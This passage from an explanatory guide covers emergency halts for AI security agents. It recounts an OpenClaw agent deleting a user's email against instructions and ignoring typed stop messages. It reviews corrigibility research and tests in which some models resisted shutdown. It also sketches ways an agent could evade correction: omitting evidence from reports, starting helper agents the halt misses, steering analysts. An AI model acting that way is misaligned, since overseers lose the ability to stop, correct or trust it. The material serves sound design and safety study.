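When an agent is isolating the wrong servers, it is usually best to make a controlled stop and then revoke the agent's access. If an intruder may have taken over the agent, the SOC should revoke its access first, even if this leaves some changes half-finished.

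Cutting the power to a motor leaves nothing to drive it, but a network switch will still carry out an isolation command after the agent that sent it has shut down.

### Why typing "stop" may not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshots of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

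Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported in Fortune the same day that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The loss may have been smaller, because one command in the screenshots covered only messages from before 15 February that were not on a list to keep. Both accounts rely on what Yue posted.

Yue explained that her inbox was too large. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit within what the model can read. Compaction removed her instruction to wait for approval. That explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

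OpenClaw's *Steering queue* documentation suggests a possible reason, although it is undated and may describe a later version. According to the page, an ordinary message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the agent is making several calls in sequence, the message can prevent the ones that haven't started, but it prevents none of the calls in a batch requested in parallel. A security agent that worked this way and requested 20 isolations in one batch would send all 20 before the model processed a message telling it to stop.

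Even then, the model has to interpret the message correctly and comply with it. Some models may resist being shut down, which is a separate problem. OpenClaw warns that a typed request to stop does not confirm that the run has stopped. Its stop commands use a separate route and report what happened. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a similar division in a coding agent, where queued messages wait for the current work to finish and a Stop button interrupts it.

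OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also lists phrases that trigger an abort, including all three that Yue typed. The user still types the phrase in the chat, but the model doesn't have to decide whether to obey it. The phrase must be the whole message, so an analyst in a hurry might type "Stop, those are backups", which would probably reach the model as ordinary guidance. According to the documentation, users should ask the agent to run a separate command to stop background processes, so that part of the stop still depends on the agent.

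A more reliable halt works even if the model never reads it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and argue for checking authority at every tool call, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start. A SOC can add the halt to that check:

allow a call only if policy permits it and no active halt covers it

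The check must run outside the model, and, as with an approval gate, the agent must not be able to bypass it. Surapani and colleagues identify enforcement while the agent is running as one of the main unresolved gaps, so a SOC should test this enforcement in any product it buys.

### What a slow halt costs

If the agent takes r actions a minute and the halt needs t minutes to take effect, the number of further actions is:

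n = r × t

At 40 isolations a minute, a halt that takes 30 seconds lets the agent isolate 20 more servers. A limit of four a minute reduces that to two. The limit matters even more if nobody notices the problem at first:

| Delay | Servers isolated at 40 a minute | Servers isolated at 4 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Halt takes 30 seconds | 20 | 2 |
| Analyst needs 3 minutes to notice, then the halt takes 30 seconds | 140 | 14 |

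These figures apply if the software spaces the actions evenly, so that a limit of four a minute means one every 15 seconds. If it only counts actions within each clock minute, the agent could isolate four servers at 02:10:59 and four more a second later.

Commands sent before the halt add to the total. If the network equipment takes 15 seconds to carry out each isolation, an agent issuing 40 a minute has about ten in progress at any moment, and blocking new calls doesn't stop them. An agent issuing four a minute would have only about one in progress.

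The limit also slows the response to a real attack. If malware is spreading through 40 servers, isolating them takes about ten minutes instead of one. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures moved to a second machine in 27 seconds. The SOC can let an analyst raise the limit once someone has confirmed an attack, or set a higher limit for laptops, where a mistaken isolation does less harm.

Even with a speed limit, an agent can do a lot of damage overnight. Surapani and colleagues call limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions "aggregation bounds", and found that existing systems handle them poorly. For the backup servers, a simple bound would be ten isolations an hour, with approval required for any more.

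### The halt, step by step

Suppose the analyst presses the halt button at 02:10. The software and the SOC's staff then have six things to do:

1. **Block new tool calls.** The check outside the model refuses every new isolation. It has to cover any other agents that the main agent started, since these may have their own credentials.
2. **Settle the calls already sent.** The software cancels the ones it can cancel safely and lets the rest finish. If the equipment hasn't replied, the software records the result as unknown.
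3. **Revoke access.** The SOC withdraws the agent's passwords, keys and tokens, including those that background jobs use.
4. **Freeze memory writes.** Otherwise the agent could store dozens of new false thefts, which other agents might retrieve within seconds.
5. **Save the trace.** The copy should include the pending calls, the retrieved memories and the state of case memory at the time of the halt.
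6. **Hand open cases to people.** Analysts receive a list of isolated servers, unfinished investigations and alerts that nobody has examined.

The software can block calls and freeze memory at the same time. It should normally settle open calls before revoking access, because it may need the same credentials to cancel them or check their results. The trace has to be saved before anyone ends the process.

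The screen should distinguish between "halt requested", "new calls blocked" and "all calls settled". Before showing "all calls settled", the software has to query the network equipment to find out which servers are offline. More generally, Zhu and Cai argue that verification should compare the observed state with the intended one, not rely on the model's own report of success.

Handing over the cases to analysts can be the slowest step. At 10,000 alerts a day and the reading speed used earlier, each hour without the agent creates about 45 hours of reading. Analysts therefore need the cases sorted by urgency, starting with isolated production servers and alerts from critical systems.

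### Half-finished and repeated actions

Isolating a server may take more than one change. Suppose the agent first tells a switch to block the server's traffic and then disables the account the server uses to reach other machines. If the halt comes between the two steps, the server is offline but its account still works. That does little harm if the upload was a backup, but if a thief had copied the account's password, they could use it from somewhere else.

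Sometimes nobody knows whether a change went through. The switch may have blocked the traffic and then lost its connection before it could confirm this. Sending the command again is safe only if it is *idempotent*, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Set this server to isolated" is idempotent, but sending "Switch this server's isolation on or off" a second time would reconnect the server. Sending "Add a blocking rule" twice may create two copies of the rule, and the server stays offline if someone later removes only one.

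A common remedy is to give each operation a unique number, so that the equipment can detect and ignore repeats. The software should also log each call before making it and the result afterwards, so that the analyst can find and check any call with no recorded result.

A compensating action makes up for an earlier action that nobody can erase. For the backup server, the analyst reconnects the network, re-enables the account and restarts the backup. This doesn't restore the original situation, because the backup finishes hours late.

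Undoing everything in the agent's log could also do damage. Suppose an analyst had already isolated one of the servers at midnight because of a real infection. The agent's command to isolate it at 02:08 changed nothing, but the log lists it as a successful isolation. An automatic undo would put the infected server back on the network. The log therefore needs to record the state before each action, and the undo should reverse only changes the agent actually made.

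Some actions can't be adequately compensated for. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions a Bloomberg report about a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts. He could apologise, but he couldn't take back messages that people had already read.

Little evidence shows how well agents can undo their own actions in production systems. Zhu and Cai, whose review runs to the end of August 2026, found that evidence for recovery was incomplete or came only from settings that researchers could reset. Researchers can reset a test network after every failed attempt, but this isn't possible on a production network because other people and programs keep changing it during recovery. A SOC should therefore rehearse each compensating action on its own equipment before letting an agent rely on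 it.

### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen when staff try to repair an automated system without stopping it first. The system was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it also acted faster than people could follow. The US financial regulator, the SEC, describes the case in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

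Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005, the firm had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed purchases and sales, and had not tested the function again. After that change, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

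On 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg on. It kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 90,000 trades a minute. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Starting around 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so whoever was watching had to know it already.

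Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which increased the losses.

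Removing recent changes is often a sensible repair, but the technicians had misjudged where the fault was. If they had disconnected SMARS first, a wrong guess would have lost them time and some customers' orders but would not have caused more unwanted trades. The equivalent mistake in the backup case would be to restore an old copy of case memory while the agent was still isolating servers. If the old copy contained more false records of theft than the current one, the agent could isolate even more servers.

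The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of direct access to the market. Its order suggested several measures that would suit a SOC, such as having a second person check new code and comparing what leaves a system with what entered it. A SOC could compare the number of isolations the agent carries out with the number of suspected attacks that analysts can confirm.

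### When the stopped system is a defender

Stopping a saw prevents it from injuring anyone, but stopping a security agent also prevents it from investigating an intruder. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, ISO 13850 excludes machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. Stopping a security agent can reduce risk if it is isolating healthy servers, but not if it is holding back a real attack.

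An intruder may want the agent to stop. They could halt it with an analyst's stolen login, or stage harmless events that make the agent look out of control so that an analyst halts it. The SOC should therefore treat a halt as a possible sign of attack. The software can alert a second person at once, through a channel independent of the account that issued the halt, and stop the agent without waiting for a reply.

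iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* notes that an emergency stop must override the machine's other functions but not impair other protective ones, such as the release of trapped people. For a SOC, this means that the sensors, ordinary detection rules and logs should keep working after a halt, and analysts must still be able to isolate or reconnect machines by hand. A reasonable safe state has four parts: the agent makes no new changes, existing containment stays in place, other monitoring continues, and people take over the urgent alerts. The agent can keep giving advice if nobody suspects that an intruder controls it, although its verdicts on the backup servers would still be wrong.

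Keeping existing containment in place is a starting point, and someone then has to review it. In the cost terms used for approvals (p for the chance of an attack, F for a wrongful isolation, L for an uncontained attack), leaving a machine isolated costs (1 − p)F on average, while reconnecting it costs pL. Isolation is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + L)

With L = 1,000 and the earlier values of F, the threshold is about 17% for a production server and 2% for a laptop. The SOC can't take p from the agent, because the agent's judgement is the reason for the halt. The analyst can instead use the change tickets to reconnect servers whose uploads match a planned move, starting with those the business needs most. Any server without a ticket stays isolated until someone has looked at it. F also rises over time, since missing a week of backups is worse than missing one.

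A narrower halt leaves more of the defence running:

| Scope | What stops in the backup case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Action on one server | The agent continues with the other servers |
| One type of action | All server isolations by agents | A real theft continues until a person isolates the server |
| One agent | Everything this agent does | Another agent with the same case memory may repeat the mistake |
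| Everything | All the SOC's agents | Alerts pile up, and only people and fixed rules remain |

Stopping all server isolations is probably the best first move here. It ends the harm while letting the agents continue to sort alerts and gather evidence. The analyst can narrow the halt after finding the cause, or widen it if the agent starts causing other damage. Halting everything makes sense if an intruder may have reached the shared memory, the credentials or the check that enforces the halt.

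### Who may halt, and what should trigger it

Any analyst on duty should be able to halt containment actions. Microsoft lets only administrators pause its triage agent, which protects against misuse but could leave an analyst searching for an administrator at night. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop that works at all times and takes a single human action. The SOC's halt control should likewise need no form or second approval, and the analyst can give the reason afterwards.

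The button also has to work from wherever the analyst is, as Yue discovered. It shouldn't run on a server that the agent can isolate, or the agent could cut off the control meant to stop it.

People notice some problems too late, so the software also needs automatic triggers. Suppose a trigger halts server isolations after the tenth in any five minutes, and the halt again takes 30 seconds. At 40 isolations a minute, the agent reaches ten in about 15 seconds and isolates about 30 servers before the halt takes effect. With the limit of four a minute, the total is about 12. Other useful triggers are several overrides in a row for the same reason and an isolation with no matching case.

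Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS. Its monitoring screen also lagged when trading was heavy, so the figures were wrong when staff most needed them. A halt trigger should therefore count commands as they pass the check outside the model, rather than rely on a report that may be delayed.

An automatic trigger can be wrong, and an attacker who knows the threshold can set it off on purpose, so it should usually stop one type of action rather than all the agents. Attackers can also exploit permissions that expire unless a control server keeps renewing them. A 30-second permission guarantees that an agent loses its access soon after it loses contact with the server, but an intruder can then disable the defence by cutting the agent's connection to the server. The SOC could let the agent keep one limited power when contact is lost,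 such as blocking a single network connection for a few minutes.

### Drills

A drill should measure the time from pressing the button to the last change on the network, because the program's "stopped" message may appear earlier. If the halt takes 30 seconds on a quiet afternoon but 90 seconds when the agent is busy, the SOC should plan for the agent to isolate 60 more servers before it stops, rather than 20.

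Yue's agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it failed on the real one. A drill with three alerts and an almost empty memory could be misleading in the same way. The SOC needs to test the halt during long investigations, parallel calls and lost connections, using dummy servers. Staff should also practise working through the handover list, including at night.

Drills carry risks of their own. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A SOC should end each drill by removing the dummy servers and test cases, checking that none of them have entered case memory, and confirming that the agent has its normal limits back.

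### Conditions for restarting

Releasing the emergency stop on a factory machine must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it, and the instructions must require an inspection first. The agent should work the same way. If the software simply resumed, it might send the isolation commands that were waiting at 02:10. By 06:00 the backups would have finished, and the analyst might have reconnected the servers. Staff should cancel all waiting commands and have the agent examine any open case from the start.

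Before a restart, the SOC should be able to answer yes to five questions:

1. Do we know what caused the failure, and have we tested the fix on the saved cases?
2. Have we corrected or rolled back the affected memory?
3. Do we know the result of every command the agent sent?
4. Does the agent have new credentials with no more access than it needs?
5. Has someone other than the person who made the fix approved the restart?

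After deleting Yue's emails, her agent apologised and wrote that it wouldn't happen again, according to The Daily Star. But the agent had already lost one instruction when its software shortened the conversation, and it could lose that promise in the same way.

The fix should also go beyond the particular fault. After the loss in 2011, Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow. In the backup case, even if the SOC deleted the false theft records and added all 200 servers to case memory, the agent could still isolate 40 servers a minute after its next mistake.

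If the SOC can't find the cause quickly and unread alerts are accumulating, it can bring the agent back in stages. At first the agent only advises, and analysts compare its verdicts with their own. If the agent's verdicts prove reliable, it may propose isolations for approval, and later carry out reversible ones at a low rate. Each stage should last long enough to include the conditions under which the agent failed, which for the backup servers means at least one full night of uploads.

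## Whether the agent will accept being corrected or stopped

Inspection, override, memory correction and halt work better if the agent doesn't evade them. An agent could leave awkward evidence out of its report, switch to a tool that needs no approval, or start a second agent that the halt doesn't cover. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't work against them.

### Why an agent might avoid correction

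An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid a shutdown. It only needs a goal that it is less likely to reach once someone stops it. Suppose a developer scores the security agent by the isolations it completes. If an isolation is worth V and the analyst blocks it with probability h, the agent expects:

(1 − h)V

Anything that lowers h, the chance of a rejection, raises the agent's expected score. If V is 10 and the agent can cut h from 30% to 10% by not mentioning that it never searched for a change ticket, its expected score rises by 2.

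Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that any capable agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction may do better by influencing the people who hold the veto than by removing it. Clark argues that even a goal of protecting human welfare doesn't rule this out, because an agent can steer a decision without hurting anyone. In a SOC, analysts could still reject the agent's proposals, but the proposals would give them little reason to do so.

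An agent may resist correction even if it knows what its developers intended. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) points out that an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent its developers from changing that goal, because the change would make it less likely to achieve the goal it has now.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies to this argument that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, so a shutdown that hurts one may serve the others. Clark also cites the philosopher Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep its options open but would be no more likely to promote its own survival than not to. Clark accepts that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength. It therefore can't be used to predict how often a particular security agent would resist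 an analyst.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues list four minimum conditions for a corrigible agent:

| Condition | Equivalent in a SOC |
|---|---|
| It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | The agent stops isolating servers when an analyst halts it |
| It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Its report says that it could not search the change tickets |
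| It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them | It warns staff that the halt button has lost its connection |
| It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it changes or creates new systems | Any helper agents it starts obey the same halt |

They then tried to meet a simplified version of these conditions with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The agent chooses the action with the highest average score. It receives its normal score if nobody presses a shutdown button, and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does.

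The difficulty is choosing the size of that reward. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can change this chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so takes effort that reduces the value of normal work to 9:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
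| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

The agent has a reason to interfere unless the reward for a button press is close to the value of its normal work, and that value changes as it works. With a reward of 4, the agent does best by preventing the press, while a reward of 15 makes it better to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming.

A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the score for normal work and U_S the score for shutting down properly. For each action the agent considers, the function adds a correction f to the shutdown score:

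f = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed]

E is the average value the agent expects after that action. The correction makes both cases equally valuable, so the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any value to change the chance of a press.

One of the two serious faults Soares and colleagues found is that the agent won't accept even a small disadvantage to make sure that the systems it builds also shut down. A security agent with this function would leave the halt out of its helper agents if that let it start them slightly faster.

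A coin toss illustrates the second fault. The agent scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose it can also build a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction to the agent's score raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the device, even though it doesn't affect how the coin lands. A security agent could similarly arrange for someone to halt it whenever an investigation went badly.

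Soares and colleagues argued that penalties for deception don't solve the problem, because the agent still has a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. They concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements, and that even defining "shut down" is difficult for an agent with work in progress.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that is trying to serve a person but is unsure what would be good for them. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If it proposes the action, the person's answer gives it some evidence about whether the action is good.

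Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the upload is a theft. Isolating the server is worth +10 if so and −20 if it is a backup. If the analyst always judges correctly, the server goes offline only in a theft:

acting = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

switching off = 0

deferring = 0.7 × 10 = 7

Now suppose the analyst errs at rate e in both directions, rejecting some justified isolations and approving some wrongful ones. Deferring is then worth:

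0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is better than acting only while e is below 6/13, or about 46%. Real analysts make mistakes for many reasons, including fatigue after a long run of requests.

The limit on e depends strongly on how confident the agent is:

| Agent's estimate that the upload is a theft | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect analyst | Highest error rate at which deferring is still better |
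|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the backup case, the false records of theft that make the agent more confident each night would also weaken its reason to ask.

Analysts may reject correct verdicts and accept wrong ones at different rates. In Bono's phishing trial, they rejected 12% of correct malicious verdicts and accepted 54% of wrong ones. At those rates, deferring to the analyst is worth about 2.9 when the agent is 70% sure, which is still better than acting. When the agent is 95% sure, deferring is worth 7.8 and acting is worth 8.5, so an agent that followed this rule would bypass the analyst.

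### What the game assumes

To accept being corrected or stopped, the agent has to be uncertain about the value of its actions and treat the person's decision as information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with no uncertainty defers only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary when the person is not fully rational. But too much uncertainty makes the agent useless, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

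In the backup server case, the main thing the agent doesn't know is that the server has moved. Even if it knows that the SOC wants to stop thefts and keep backups running, the argument for deferring still holds, because the analyst may know about the move.

Soares and colleagues object that this uncertainty covers too little. Their example is a system that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study which drugs satisfy people most, and would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. Similarly, a security agent that learned what analysts want from how quickly they approve its proposals might be unsure which proposals they like and still resist a change to how it measures what they like.

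The game also makes the person the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

The person must also be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may misunderstand a competent person. In one example, an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like a certain hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. Booking at once becomes the better choice if the assistant has just over a 1.2% chance of mistaking "yes" for "no" and vice versa.

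*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even when it serves a perfectly rational person. Surprisingly, allowing limited communication between them can make the agent defer less. A security agent that has read thousands of log entries has private information when the analyst overseeing it has read only a summary, though the analyst may also know things that aren't in the logs.

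Finally, the game treats waiting as harmless. If waiting causes an average loss of w, deferring in the first example is worth 7 − w − 13e. With w = 3, deferring is the better choice only if the analyst's error rate is below 23%, and once w reaches 6, even a perfect analyst isn't worth waiting for. Asking can also change the person's preferences, as Neth notes, and this may give the agent a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He adds that some cautious decision rules, which give extra weight to the worst outcome, can lead an agent to refuse information that takes no time or effort to get, because it might be misleading.

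Thorstad defends the central idea against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a person's request to stop is evidence that continuing could go badly, so it should change what the agent expects. A message such as "Stop, those are backups" also includes the fact the agent was missing. This reply works only if the agent treats the message as evidence and cares about the harm it describes.

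A language model might not calculate expected values, so the game is a better guide to what a designer should encourage, such as honest uncertainty and attention to analysts' answers, than to what a security agent will do.

### How interruptions can bias learning

The off-switch game is played once, but analysts interrupt a security agent repeatedly. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how repeated interruptions affect agents that learn from rewards. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot therefore averages 0.5 for outdoor work, less than for sorting, and learns to stay inside. This is unintended, because carrying boxes is still the more important job.

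Whether an agent learns this lesson depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods both add the immediate reward r to the value of what comes next, with γ as the weight on the future:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

Suppose the software treats the shutdown as an action the person forces on the robot. Q-learning ignores the forced action and values being outside at 1, the value of the best action the robot could take there. Sarsa includes the forced action, so its estimate falls towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong therefore call Q-learning safely interruptible. Their modified form of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the calculation with one the agent would have chosen itself.

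These results describe what the agent learns in the long run. For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the proofs require a finite environment that the agent keeps exploring, so interruptions can't block an action every time. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every method could be made safe in this way, and they named policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search includes common methods for training language models.

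### When the memory of an interruption becomes a penalty

Case memory can change a security agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An agent could therefore develop something like the warehouse robot's bias without further training. This is an inference from Orseau and Armstrong's work, which did not examine this kind of memory.

Suppose the agent needs approval to isolate a server but can block a single network connection on its own. It has proposed ten isolations, and analysts rejected seven because the uploads it had flagged were backups. It has also made ten blocks, which nobody reviewed. If the software records every interrupted case as a failure and every other case as a success, isolation has a 30% success rate and blocking has a 100% rate. An agent that retrieves these records may start to prefer blocks, even for a theft that calls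 for isolation. But the 100% rate only means that nobody stopped the blocks, some of which may also have cut off backups.

Memory software that ranks records by how often they helped, as MemGuard does, could strengthen this effect. But if the software counts every escalated case as a success because escalated cases close quickly, the effect could reverse, and the agent may learn to escalate everything.

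Storing the analyst's reason as a fact gives the agent something different to learn from:

| Later alert | Memory says "Isolation rejected: failure" | Memory says "This upload was the backup job, confirmed by a change ticket" |
|---|---|---|
| The same backup the next night | The agent may avoid proposing isolation without knowing that the upload is harmless | The agent can recognise the backup |
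| A real theft from the same server | The agent may choose a step that needs no approval, or do nothing | The upload doesn't match the job, so the agent investigates |
| A backup from another server that has just moved | The agent may avoid isolation for the wrong reason | The agent has a reason to look for a change ticket |

The penalty can be a correct signal, since those seven isolations were mistakes and the agent should propose fewer like them. But the record doesn't show whether the mistake was isolating a backup, isolating any server, or asking an analyst.

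Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes is also likely to bias learning. In this example, it would leave only the three approved isolations, so the agent would appear never to have been wrong.

The SOC can instead keep the interruption in the trace, store the reason in case memory, and give the interruption no score. If the analyst gave no reason, the entry can state that a person stopped the action and that nobody knows whether it was justified. To test whether its own agent has the bias, the SOC can replay the same alerts twice, first with interruptions stored as failures and then as facts, and count how often the agent chooses a step that avoids approval in each run.

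### A motive or confused instructions

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. The results varied widely by model and by the wording of the instructions.

Researchers disagree mainly about how far clear instructions prevent models from resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and reports that it disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) also connects it to unfinished tasks. Neither explanation requires a general wish to survive. Thorstad thinks most of the evidence points to unclear requests, but notes that one model still resisted occasionally after a very strong instruction.

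An agent that keeps isolating servers because it puts its task above a halt order does the same damage as one that is trying to survive, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent is confused about which takes priority, the SOC can state in the agent's instructions that a halt takes priority over every open case. If training has given the agent a strong tendency to finish tasks, clearer instructions may only make the problem less frequent.

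### Willing agents and enforced limits

One approach is to make the agent willing to accept correction. Another is to enforce correction from outside through access rights, for example by revoking the agent's credentials. Surapani and colleagues take the second approach and argue that safety can't depend on the model's alignment alone.

| | Willing agent | Enforced correction |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The agent's training carries over to new situations, and the agent understands the correction and knows who sent it | Every action passes through a check the agent can't alter, the permissions are right, and someone intervenes in time |
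| How it can fail in the backup case | The agent loses the instruction to wait, or obeys a false message from an intruder | The agent persuades the analyst to approve a wrongful isolation, or does harm with a tool it is allowed to use |

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's willingness to be corrected or stopped carries over to new situations. Thorstad describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramár that training does not determine an agent's goals in situations it has not experienced. If every goal that fits the training is equally likely, an agent may well avoid shutdown in a new setting. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because current models learn general features of situations. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary cases, but a SOC also faces intruders who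 look for unusual cases where the agent behaves differently.

Making an agent willing to be corrected or stopped may also reduce its performance. Thorstad examines agents trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so no reason to prolong their own operation. In simple test environments, these agents can miss rewards they could have collected by continuing. A security agent trained this way might stop an investigation before it found the change ticket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to defer but lowers the value of its work.

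Enforcement doesn't require knowing what the agent is trying to do, but it controls only actions the SOC has thought to restrict. It also can't ensure that the agent reports honestly. An agent that needs an analyst's approval to isolate servers can still leave out the evidence that would have led the analyst to refuse. Soares and colleagues call it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable system may find a gap its designers missed.

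A willing agent, however, may accept correction from the wrong person. If an intruder's file contains the message "The SOC has halted this investigation", an agent that readily obeys such messages could stop investigating a real theft. Software outside the model has to verify that the order came from an analyst. That software also has to work when the agent crashes, misreads an order or falls under an intruder's control, since the agent's good intentions don't help in those cases.

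A SOC can test enforcement fairly directly by using the agent's account to attempt a forbidden isolation on a dummy server and confirming that the equipment blocks it. The agent's willingness to be corrected or stopped is harder to test, because even if it has accepted every correction so far, its task may not yet have given it a strong reason to refuse. Good behaviour in tests is therefore a reason to trust the agent's reports somewhat more, but not to give it control over its own credentials or the halt mechanism.
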